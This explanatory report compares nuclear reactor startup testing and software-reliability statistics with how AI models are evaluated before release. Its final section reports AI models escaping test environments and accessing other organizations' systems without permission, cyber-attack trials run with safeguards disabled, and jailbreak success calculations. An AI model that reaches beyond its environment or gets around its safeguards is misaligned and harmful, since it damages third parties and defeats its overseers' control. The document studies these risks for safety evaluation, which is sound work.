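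Operators also deliberately cause some upsets. At 10% to 20% power, they disconnect the turbine generator and all outside power at the same time. At full power, they trip the turbine, suddenly remove the electrical load, and close the main steam valves. They show that the smallest permitted crew can shut the reactor down from outside the control room.

The owner writes acceptance criteria for each test in advance, with help from the plant's designers. For tests during power ascension, predictions of the results should use the plant's expected condition instead of the pessimistic assumptions of an accident analysis. Suppose engineers expect a temperature to rise by 20°C, but pessimistic assumptions give 30°C. A measured rise of 28°C would look safe against the pessimistic figure, even though it is 8°C more than the engineers expected.

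The owner's designated staff review the results and decide whether to raise the power. NRC inspectors watch some tests and independently check a sample of the results, but they do not approve each increase. *Licensing Approach for First Plant Only Tests / First Three Plant Tests*, a presentation on the license conditions for the Vogtle plant in Georgia, states that the owner only had to notify the NRC of "successful completion" to proceed to the next level.

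If a result falls outside the criteria, the owner can repair the equipment and repeat the test, or reduce power while engineers investigate. The owner can also accept a component that did not perform as predicted, but must justify this in the startup report. Accepting it is reasonable when the component is sound and the prediction was wrong. Engineers should then check whether the same mistake affects the accident analysis.

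### Extra tests for the first AP1000s

Some tests are necessary only on the first plant or first few plants of a design. For the AP1000, Westinghouse specified seven tests for the first plant and two for the first three plants. These tests were meant to measure physical behavior that should be the same in every AP1000, at a size and in a configuration that earlier scaled tests could not fully reproduce.

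| Test | Plants | What the finished plant could add |
|---|---|---|
| Heating of the refueling water tank | First | Mixing in the real tank around the complete heat exchanger, instead of three tubes |
| Vibration of parts inside the vessel | First | Vibration caused by the flow in a full-size vessel |
| Temperatures in the pressurizer's connecting pipe | First | Whether hot and cooler water form layers that strain the installed pipe |
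| Hot circulation through the makeup tanks | First three | Natural circulation through full-size tanks and pipes |
| Release of pressure through the depressurization valves | First three | Flow from the real cooling system through the installed valves and pipes |
| Natural circulation through the submerged heat exchanger | First | Heat removal in the real cooling system without pumps |
| Natural circulation through the steam generators | First | The same, by a different route |
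| One control rod out of line with its group | First | The effect on power distribution in a nuclear core |
| Changing power to follow electricity demand | First | Control of the whole plant as its power changes |

The first five tests took place before fuel loading, the two natural circulation tests at low power, and the last two during power ascension. Sanmen 1 in China completed all nine successfully, and Sanmen 2 and Haiyang 1 completed the two tests required of the first three plants, according to *Technical Report on Lessons Learnt from Implementation of the Common Position* (2021) from MDEP, a program through which national regulators cooperate on new designs. The report contains no measured temperatures or flows, so it does not show how close the results came to their limits.

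The special tests took time. Sanmen 1 and Haiyang 1 each heated up and cooled down twice before fuel loading, whereas later AP1000s should need only one cycle. Power Magazine's *Now Two AP1000 Reactors in Commercial Operation, Vogtle Makes Progress Too* reports that Haiyang 1 had to run at full power for 168 hours before entering commercial operation.

### Why Vogtle did not repeat them

Southern Nuclear, which operates Vogtle, originally planned to run all nine tests there. Starting in August 2018, it instead submitted four requests for the NRC to accept the Chinese results. The NRC approved them between January 2019 and January 2020, so neither Vogtle 3 nor Vogtle 4 had to repeat the tests.

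The technical argument was good. Southern Nuclear's *Request for License Amendment* reports that the company checked that the relevant systems followed the same standard design in both countries, and reviewed the test procedures and results. Two of its employees watched tests at Sanmen 2, and NRC inspectors observed several tests at the site. Vogtle still had to test its own equipment for manufacturing and installation faults.

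Three successful tests would prove little by themselves. If each plant independently had a 63% chance of failing a test, three plants would still all pass about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05

The Chinese results therefore support Vogtle only to the extent that the plants are physically alike.

MDEP compared the decision with 21 preconditions that regulators had agreed on for reusing first-plant tests, and found that three were not met. No independent expert panel had overseen the tests, Westinghouse had not formally stated that repeating them was unnecessary, and the NRC had not considered the practice that Vogtle's operators would lose. MDEP concluded that US rules did not require these steps and that the operators would get enough practice from their training and the remaining tests.

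The missing panel is the most serious of the three. Southern Nuclear decided to rely on the Chinese tests only after the tests done before fuel loading were complete, and it had a financial reason to rely on them since, as MDEP remarked, "it always costs less not to do the test."

Later projects will probably rely on the same results. Power Magazine reports that Westinghouse has made Vogtle 4, as built, the standard reference for new AP1000s.

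### The startup of Vogtle 3

Vogtle 3 reached criticality on March 6, 2023, and first supplied electricity to the grid on April 1. It reached full power on May 29 and entered commercial operation on July 31, almost five months after criticality.

Tests before criticality revealed a vibrating pipe in a backup cooling system, and workers had to add braces. In June, a faulty seal for the hydrogen that cools the main generator delayed commercial operation by another month.

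Operators have to check for faults like these at each plant, because a test in China cannot show whether a seal in Georgia is sound. Neither fault cast doubt on the physics of passive cooling. Startup tests miss some plant-specific faults, as the later pump trouble at Sanmen 2 showed.

### The loss-of-cooling tests at the HTR-PM

The HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in eastern China, has two helium-cooled pebble-bed reactors that share a turbine. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* reports that their cores produce about one-thirtieth as much heat per cubic meter as the core of a commercial pressurized-water reactor. The designers expected decay heat to pass through the core and the vessel wall to a passive cooling system outside.

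Engineers from Tsinghua University tested this on one reactor at a time, starting each test at 200 megawatts of heat. Tsinghua University's *Chinese HTR-PM Demo begins commercial operation* dates the tests to August 13 and September 1, 2023, but *Testing the feasibility of multi-module HTR NPP* (Dong, 2025) dates the first to August 23.

*The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an article by the German safety organization GRS, describes how the engineers switched off the power supply, which stopped the helium blower and the feedwater pumps. They also isolated the steam generator. The reactor then shut down automatically as its control rods went in. Only the helium pressure was actively controlled, to protect the equipment.

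After a long, steady run at 200 megawatts, a reactor would, by the usual percentages, produce about 13 megawatts of decay heat just after shutdown, 3 megawatts after an hour and 0.8 megawatts after a day. Duckett, in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*, reports that engineers followed the temperatures for 50 hours. The temperature peaked at around 900°C, well below the fuel's limit of 1,620°C, then fell and leveled off. Nuclear Engineering International reports that conditions stabilized in about 35 hours and that the fuel did not deteriorate.

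This is strong evidence that a commercial-size reactor of this type can lose decay heat without pumps. But each reactor is designed for 250 megawatts, and a test starting at that power would have left about 25% more decay heat to remove. The helium also stayed under pressure, which helped it carry heat by natural circulation. GRS considers passive cooling sufficient even if the helium escapes, but this conclusion comes from calculations.

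Because the control rods went in, the HTR-PM tests did not show whether the reactors would shut themselves down without them. Japan's atomic energy agency, JAEA, tested that in a smaller helium-cooled reactor by stopping all the helium circulators and keeping the rods out. The power fell to almost zero by itself, and the fuel stayed below 1,600°C. The test started at 30 megawatts, which was the reactor's full power but less than a sixth of the power in each HTR-PM test (Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025, *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR*). Nobody has yet done the same test in a reactor as large as those of the HTR-PM.

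Tsinghua University calls the HTR-PM "inherently safe". GRS objects that a reactor can be inherently protected against one accident and still be vulnerable to others. Steam from a broken tube could enter the core, increase its reactivity and corrode the graphite. Air could also damage the core, though GRS considers a large inflow unlikely because it would require two leaks at once.

Later tests examined how the two reactors affect each other through their shared turbine, something a test of a single reactor could not have shown. Dong reports that the control system kept the plant stable when engineers tripped the turbine or shut down a reactor.

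### Accidents, aging cores and sunk costs

The NRC advises owners not to run startup tests that go beyond the conditions in their accident analysis. The worst accidents therefore remain untested at full size, and a code that predicts a turbine trip well may still mispredict them.

A fresh core also responds to temperature changes differently from an older one. At the start of a fuel cycle, a pressurized-water reactor has a lot of boron in its water to offset the extra fuel. When the water warms and expands, some of the boron leaves the core, which partly cancels the drop in reactivity from weaker moderation. Late in the cycle little boron remains, so the same temperature change affects reactivity more. If a steam pipe then broke and suddenly cooled the water, reactivity could rise more than expected from the startup measurements. Owners can measure the temperature effect again later in the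 cycle, but by then the plant has been operating commercially for months.

Money already spent can also affect how an owner interprets a bad result. The staff who release a hold work for the company that loses income during a delay. The NRC adds some pressure by treating a very slow power ascension as a possible sign of poor maintenance or design. Vogtle's owners accepted a delay to repair a generator seal, but that repair was small compared with the cost of the plant. A result that called for permanently lower power would be much harder to accept, because the owner would lose income for as long as the plant ran. Acceptance criteria written before the test offer some protection, provided NRC inspectors look closely at any later argument for accepting a result that missed them.

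## Digital safety systems and the limits of software testing

During startup, operators cause a few upsets to check that the plant shuts itself down. The protection system drops the control rods when temperature, pressure, neutron flux or another monitored quantity leaves its safe range. In most new plants this system runs on software, and a few successful shutdowns provide almost no evidence about rare software faults. With thousands more tests, engineers can show that the system fails no more than about once in 1,000 or 10,000 demands, but showing a much lower failure rate would take years or decades of testing. Regulators therefore also ask what would happen if the software failed, and they often want a different kind of system to back it up.

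### Why identical computers can fail together

A typical protection system has four identical channels and shuts the reactor down if any two of them call for it. It fails only if at least three channels fail at once. If each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, the probability of that is about

4 × 0.001³ = 4 × 10⁻⁹

or 1 in 250 million. Four channels are thus a very good defense against a broken sensor or a burnt-out circuit. They are no defense against a mistake in the program, because all four computers run the same program on nearly the same readings. If the 1 in 1,000 came entirely from such a mistake, the whole system would also fail about once in 1,000 demands.

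Software fails because of faults that programmers introduce when they write or change the code, not because it wears out. Each fault stays hidden until an input triggers it. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that these failures look random because the inputs arrive at random. Engineers can therefore estimate a probability of failure per demand, even though the program is either right or wrong for each input.

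Safety margins help much less with software than with steel. If a beam holds twice its normal load, an engineer can infer that it will hold the normal one. But a program that responds correctly at 300°C and 310°C could still fail at 305°C. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that particular combinations of events cause software failures, whereas many mechanical failures come from too much of some identifiable stress.

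### How many tests a claim requires

The reasoning behind the rule of three also shows how many failure-free tests a claim requires. To claim with 99% confidence that a program fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, engineers need enough tests, *n*, that a program exactly at that limit would have less than a 1% chance of passing them all:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ < 0.01

*n* > ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 46,000

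For a failure probability of at most *p*, 99% confidence requires about 4.6/*p* tests, compared with 3/*p* for 95%.

| Claim: at most one failure in | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence | Time at ten minutes per test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demands | 460 | 3 days |
| 1,000 demands | 4,600 | 1 month |
| 10,000 demands | 46,000 | 11 months |
| 100,000 demands | 460,000 | 9 years |
| 1 million demands | 4.6 million | 88 years |

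Engineers can save time by testing several copies of the equipment at once. University of Bristol researchers have modeled software running on simulated hardware, which could allow a very large number of simultaneous tests, according to the university's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy*. The simulated hardware would have to behave like the real equipment.

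If the program fails a test, engineers have to correct it and start counting again, because the correction may have introduced a new fault.

Protection systems are easier to test than most critical software. Bishop and Povyakalo note in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2016) that the program normally starts each demand from the same state, and that the right answer, to shut down the reactor, is easy to determine.

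Reactor safety systems are rarely called on to act. If a plant needs an emergency shutdown once a year, a shutdown system that fails once in 10,000 demands will fail about once in 10,000 years. Flight control software, by contrast, has to work continuously. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

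### Why tests must match real demands

The calculation assumes that each kind of demand makes up the same share of the tests as it will in operation. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example in which 3,000 failure-free tests of five kinds of demand support a claim of at most about 1 failure in 1,000 demands, at 95% confidence. One kind gets only 6 tests because the engineers expect it to make up 0.2% of demands. If its real share is 10.2%, the upper bound on the probability of failure per demand rises to 1 in 25.

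The bound rises so much because six successes are weak evidence. A program that failed on 39% of these demands would still pass all six tests about 5% of the time. Even if it handled every other demand perfectly, its overall failure rate could be

0.39 × 0.102 ≈ 0.04

Another 300 tests of the neglected kind of demand would lower the bound to about 1 in 450. Adding these tests takes little effort, but engineers can do so only for kinds of demand they have thought of.

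A plant's probabilistic risk assessment can help engineers choose realistic tests. In a study described by the NRC, researchers used the risk assessment for Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor to work out when a digital system there would have to act. Tests chosen this way will reproduce any mistakes in the risk assessment.

### Other evidence for stricter claims

Littlewood and Strigini examined whether other evidence could support claims that testing cannot, starting with failure-free operation. If a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer with no earlier knowledge of it should expect an even chance of failure within the next 1,000. An observer who wants to claim a million hours without failure after such a short test must have been almost convinced of that claim before the test.

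Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system, engineers needed nearly 12 times as much total testing to make the estimated average time between failures 3.6 times longer.

A good development method provides some assurance, but few methods have a long enough record. If a method has met its reliability target in all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it will succeed again is

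(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. Even this is optimistic, because it treats the new project as similar to the old ones.

Mathematical proof can rule out some faults without testing. But a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may omit something about the real plant. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all these kinds of evidence would justify more confidence than any one of them, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

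### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system follows the majority output. If the programs failed independently, three moderately reliable ones could make a very reliable system. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

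Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

Six of the versions never failed, and the average version failed about once in 1,400 inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations more. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

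Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis affected versions from both universities, so the programmers had not simply learned the same bad habits from one teacher.

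Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and every program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input but never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000, so independence would predict that two programs fail together on one in a million. They actually do so on

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

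or 1 in 10,000.

Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that groups of three versions failed on about 1 input in 25,000 on average, roughly 17 times less often than a single version. But if the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that the groups would have failed on only about 1 input in 900,000.

### The dispute over the experiment

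Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that the programmers had worked too casually and tested too little, and that the problem was too small to allow much variety. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

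Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the acceptance tests, and that the resulting programs were more reliable than those from the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages, compared with 6 for theirs, partly because it prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. Counting identical faults also could not establish independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not tested whether the failures were independent.

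Knight and Leveson's best reply was an experiment led by NASA, in which researchers developed 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's. The failures in that experiment were also not independent, so the result did not depend on one problem or one group of students. However, all these programs were small, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied and did not claim that N-version programming was useless.

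No experiment of this kind can show that highly reliable programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Researchers who ran them for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume independence and calculate a joint failure rate about a thousand times too low.

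Language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and people have begun to experiment with N-version programming again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The lower cost removes one old objection, but versions written by copies of the same model may share its mistakes.

### How the NRC deals with software failure

The NRC's policy on digital systems dates from 1993, when the commissioners responded to a staff paper called SECY-93-087. An applicant had to do four things:

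1. Assess whether the plant has enough layers of protection, of sufficiently different kinds, to cope with a common-cause failure of its digital system.
2. Add such a failure to each event in the plant's accident analysis and calculate the result, using realistic assumptions if it wishes.
3. If the failure could disable a safety function, provide a diverse backup that is unlikely to fail for the same reason.
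4. Give operators displays and manual controls that do not depend on the digital system.

The designer assumes that the safety software will fail and shows that the plant can still be kept safe, so nobody has to know how likely the failure is. The backup can be a system of lower safety grade if its quality is good enough, or an operator who has enough time to act.

The drawback is that an applicant might have to add a backup even where it would reduce risk very little. NRC staff asked in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (SECY-22-0076, 2022) for permission to consider risk. The commissioners approved the request, with edits, on May 25, 2023. Under NRC's *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023), an applicant can avoid adding a diverse backup by showing that a common-cause failure would not contribute significantly to risk, or that other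 measures adequately prevent it or limit its effects.

The staff wrote that there was too little experience to reliably estimate the probability of a common-cause software failure. An applicant can instead assume a pessimistic probability and show that the risk of core damage hardly rises. But for the systems most important to safety, the staff said they could not approve a calculation that assumes good design techniques make the failure less likely. This restriction is sensible, given how many tests it would take to demonstrate a low probability. Using a pessimistic probability still relies on the plant's risk model, which must include everything that a software failure could disable.

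The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to apply risk arguments to the manual controls as well. The NRC staff opposed this because operators without independent controls could not take over if the digital system failed. The commissioners kept the requirement for independent manual controls but allowed applicants to propose another approach with a comparable level of safety. That option could matter for new reactors without a conventional control room.

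The NRC's commissioners told the staff to issue guidance by May 24, 2024. The NRC responded to public comments as it revised Branch Technical Position 7-19, its guidance for reviewers. An earlier revision had reserved the most rigorous analysis for the systems most important to safety.

### Sizewell B and the UK EPR

Sizewell B, a pressurized-water reactor on England's east coast, has two protection systems. Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament, describes a plan for a computer-based primary system to protect against all faults and a secondary system without computers to protect against the "less unlikely" ones.

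The backup could leave out the rarest faults because they would seldom coincide with a failure of the primary system. Suppose the primary system fails once in 1,000 demands. If a fault occurs once a year, the primary system alone would leave the plant unprotected about once in 1,000 years. Adding an equally reliable and independent backup would reduce that to about once in a million years. For a fault that occurs only once in 1,000 years, the primary system alone would achieve the same rate.

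Bishop and Povyakalo report that engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the primary system to support a claim of no more than 1 failure in 1,000 demands. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have a 0.7% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of passing them all. In *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (1992), Daly and Orme found that common-cause failures, not random breakdowns, limited the reliability that the owner could claim for each system.

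In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a study group that advised Britain's nuclear safety authorities recommended that plants should not need more reliability from software than anyone can demonstrate. The group also wanted designers to avoid unnecessary complexity and keep the most critical functions separate from the rest. It considered extreme reliability claims "not believable" if they assumed that two software systems failed completely independently. A backup without computers, like the one at Sizewell B, avoids sharing programming errors with the main system, but both could still be based on the same mistaken idea of what the plant needs.

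British regulators treat about 1 failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate that anyone can justify claiming for a computer-based safety system. They require two separate lines of evidence rather than testing alone, as *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK* (Parkes, 2022) describes. The developer must show excellent work at every stage from specification to commissioning, and assessors must examine the software independently, using different methods from the developer's.

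The UK EPR, the pressurized-water reactor under construction at Hinkley Point C, follows the same approach. It has a computer-based protection system, other computer-based control systems and a non-computerized backup. EDF Energy's safety report (2012) includes both lines of evidence and lists statistical testing among the independent checks.

The regulator, ONR, also addressed how the systems could affect one another. The protection system had to send data to other systems over the network without receiving any, so that a fault elsewhere could not reach it that way. The safety case also had to justify the few hardwired links and the reliability figures for the systems, both separately and in combination. The combined figure is the hardest to support, because tests of each system alone cannot show how often they would fail together.

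## Evidence gathered before an AI model is released

AI models are software too, but they are much harder to test than a reactor protection system, which has one job. A large AI model answers almost any request. It can also act as an agent, working toward a goal over many steps with little supervision, and in that role it can write programs and operate other computers, so nobody can list every situation it will meet.

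Before releasing a model, developers look mainly for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. Their tests can show convincingly that a model has such an ability, but they are much weaker evidence that it does not. No US federal law yet requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

### Reactor evidence and its AI counterparts

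| Reactor evidence | AI counterpart | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Separate-effects test | Test of one ability, such as finding a flaw in a program | Close in form, but it is less clear which abilities matter |
| Integral test | Trial of an agent with tools in a realistic environment | Fairly close, with distortions of its own |
| Safety analysis code | Trend in the abilities of successive models | Weak, because no physical laws support the trend |
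| Power ascension | Release to a few users, then to more | Partial, because the model has its full abilities from the start |

Most of these AI tests measure how much harm a model could do if nothing stopped it, whereas most reactor tests check whether a safety feature works. Reactor designers also have to know how much radioactive material a core contains, but they get a license by showing that the barriers will hold it in. For an AI model, the barriers are safeguards such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring what users do with it.

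### Single tasks and whole attacks

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on short tasks and longer scenarios. On the short tasks, the average success rate rose from 94% to 100% for simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% for evading detection.

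A small gain on single tasks can make a large difference to a whole attack. Suppose an attack requires 50 steps in a row. A model that succeeds at each step 94% of the time would complete the attack with a probability of

0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

At 99% per step, the probability would be about 0.61. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents can retry a failed step and some steps are harder than others. But they show how two models with similar scores on single tasks could differ greatly in what they can accomplish.

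### The Zero Energy test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a difference of this kind in late 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes trials on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. Unlike earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak path for models to find. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

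| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is enough to establish the ability. A model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the 95% lower bound on Astra's success rate in this network is about 78%. Showing that a model almost never does something would take thousands of runs, as it does to show that a protection system almost never fails.

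The AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect public use. This was a sound choice for measuring the hazard, since an attacker might steal a model or get around its safeguards. The test also had two flaws, similar to scaling distortions, that made the attack easier. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. Repeating the test with the error corrected and defenders present would show how much these flaws mattered, as the NRC's extra test did for the undersized tank at ROSA.

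The institute said its results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the company's rating for the most dangerous cyber abilities. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is good evidence of the second ability, but one simulated network cannot establish the first. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Both evaluators may be right, because "hardened" has no agreed measure, just as section 50.43(e) does not define "sufficient" data.

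Evidence about the safeguards comes from other tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would get through at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

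In practice, the attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky. Two layers of protection are much better than one, unless the same trick defeats both. A closer counterpart to an integral safety test would give an attacker the public model, with all its safeguards on, and measure how often attacks succeed.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before OpenAI released it, and published the results on December 1, about two weeks after the release. OpenAI could use the findings to decide whether to release the model, but the public could not examine them beforehand.

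### Anthropic's biology threshold

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not crossed CB-2.

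An integral test of this ability would mean trying to make a new weapon, which nobody can responsibly do, so evaluators have to use partial tests. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists attempts by experts to obtain dangerous help, automated tests, and "uplift" trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance. The company has to judge whether success at the parts would be enough to produce a weapon.

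Anthropic's judgments on earlier models suggest that the margin is small. It called its conclusion for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards. It said it held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". A reactor's reviewers can compare the uncertainty with the margin, but Anthropic's threshold describes a human skill, so neither its margin nor its uncertainty is expressed as a number.

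Besides applying the threshold, Anthropic limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and kept biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the version for wider release. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company developed the separate Fable models because of the risk of cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Like a conservative margin in a reactor design, these precautions offer some protection even if the judgment about CB-2 is wrong.

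Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. The cyber results give this doubt some support. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on Irregular's short network tasks but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which its successor solved in every completed run. A similar jump in biology could be harder to detect because biology has no equivalent of Zero Energy.

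### Capability trends and staged release

A safety analysis code can predict accidents that nobody has tested, partly because mass and energy are conserved in the plant as they are in the laboratory. An AI capability trend is not based on a comparable conservation law and, like a code's closure relationships, is unreliable far outside the tested range.

Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's ability to automate AI research was on the expected trend and well below that of its human engineers. The trend is reasonable supporting evidence because Anthropic and the outside evaluator METR also tested the model itself, but it would be a poor reason to skip those tests. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

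A staged release lets a developer find problems while few people are using a model. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra had to pass an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use it internally. This requirement is similar to a hold point in a reactor startup. The company that wants to use the model decides whether it has passed. Reactor owners also decide when to end a hold, but NRC inspectors check some of their results.

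The stages can also be very short. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra would go to a limited set of organizations on the first day and to all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The Vogtle 3 reactor, by contrast, took almost five months to go from its first chain reaction to commercial operation. A few days may reveal common faults, but not misuse that takes weeks to plan. The first organizations with access may also use the model very differently from the public.

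Low power also protects people because a reactor at 5% power produces much less decay heat than one at full power. Limiting an AI model to 5% of its eventual users does not offer the same protection, because the model is just as capable in each user's hands. Testing itself can cause harm, which is why the NRC can require extra protection around a prototype plant. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

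### Safety cases for AI

Developers still need an argument that connects their test results to a decision to release a model. British nuclear operators use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Marie Buhl and colleagues proposed in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) that developers of the most advanced AI models write them too. Each case would define its scope and safety objectives, then present arguments and evidence that the model meets those objectives. Companies could use the cases for their own decisions, and regulators could require them.

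A much simplified case for a model below Anthropic's higher biology threshold might run as follows:

1. Releasing the model will not substantially raise the risk of an attack with a new biological weapon.
2. This is because the model cannot replace the experts such an attack would need.
3. The evidence is that it performed worse than experts in tests of the hardest steps.
4. The testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability.

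Writing out the argument makes it easier to challenge. A critic could accept every test result and still reject the fourth step, because attackers may find a better way to use the model than the testers did.

For the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI has to argue that its safeguards will prevent serious misuse, because it can no longer rely on what the models cannot do. The refusal and monitoring results therefore matter much more.

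Developers have since published documents that serve part of this purpose. In 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would sabotage human work, and it now publishes broader risk reports. Google DeepMind's safety framework calls for a safety case review before releasing a model that reaches certain capability thresholds. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. The card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

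Safety engineers have objected that AI safety cases depart from established practice. In older industries, engineers start with a systematic search for hazards while they can still change the design. They link each hazard to a safeguard, have independent assessors challenge the argument, and update the case for as long as the system operates. AI developers more often start from a short list of catastrophic threats, assess a model they have already trained, and compare the results with thresholds they set themselves.

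The objection is strongest on independence, because a company could at any time bring in assessors with the power to reject its argument. The objection is harder to act on when it concerns hazards. Reactor engineers can trace how a stuck valve would affect the core, but nobody can yet trace most of a large model's behavior to particular parts of the model.

Following established practice is no guarantee either. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 programs, has warned that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway.

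### What US developers have agreed to do

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Mascellino reports that they agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the work. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

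The accord itself set no dates. In December, the companies agreed to the following deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
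| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

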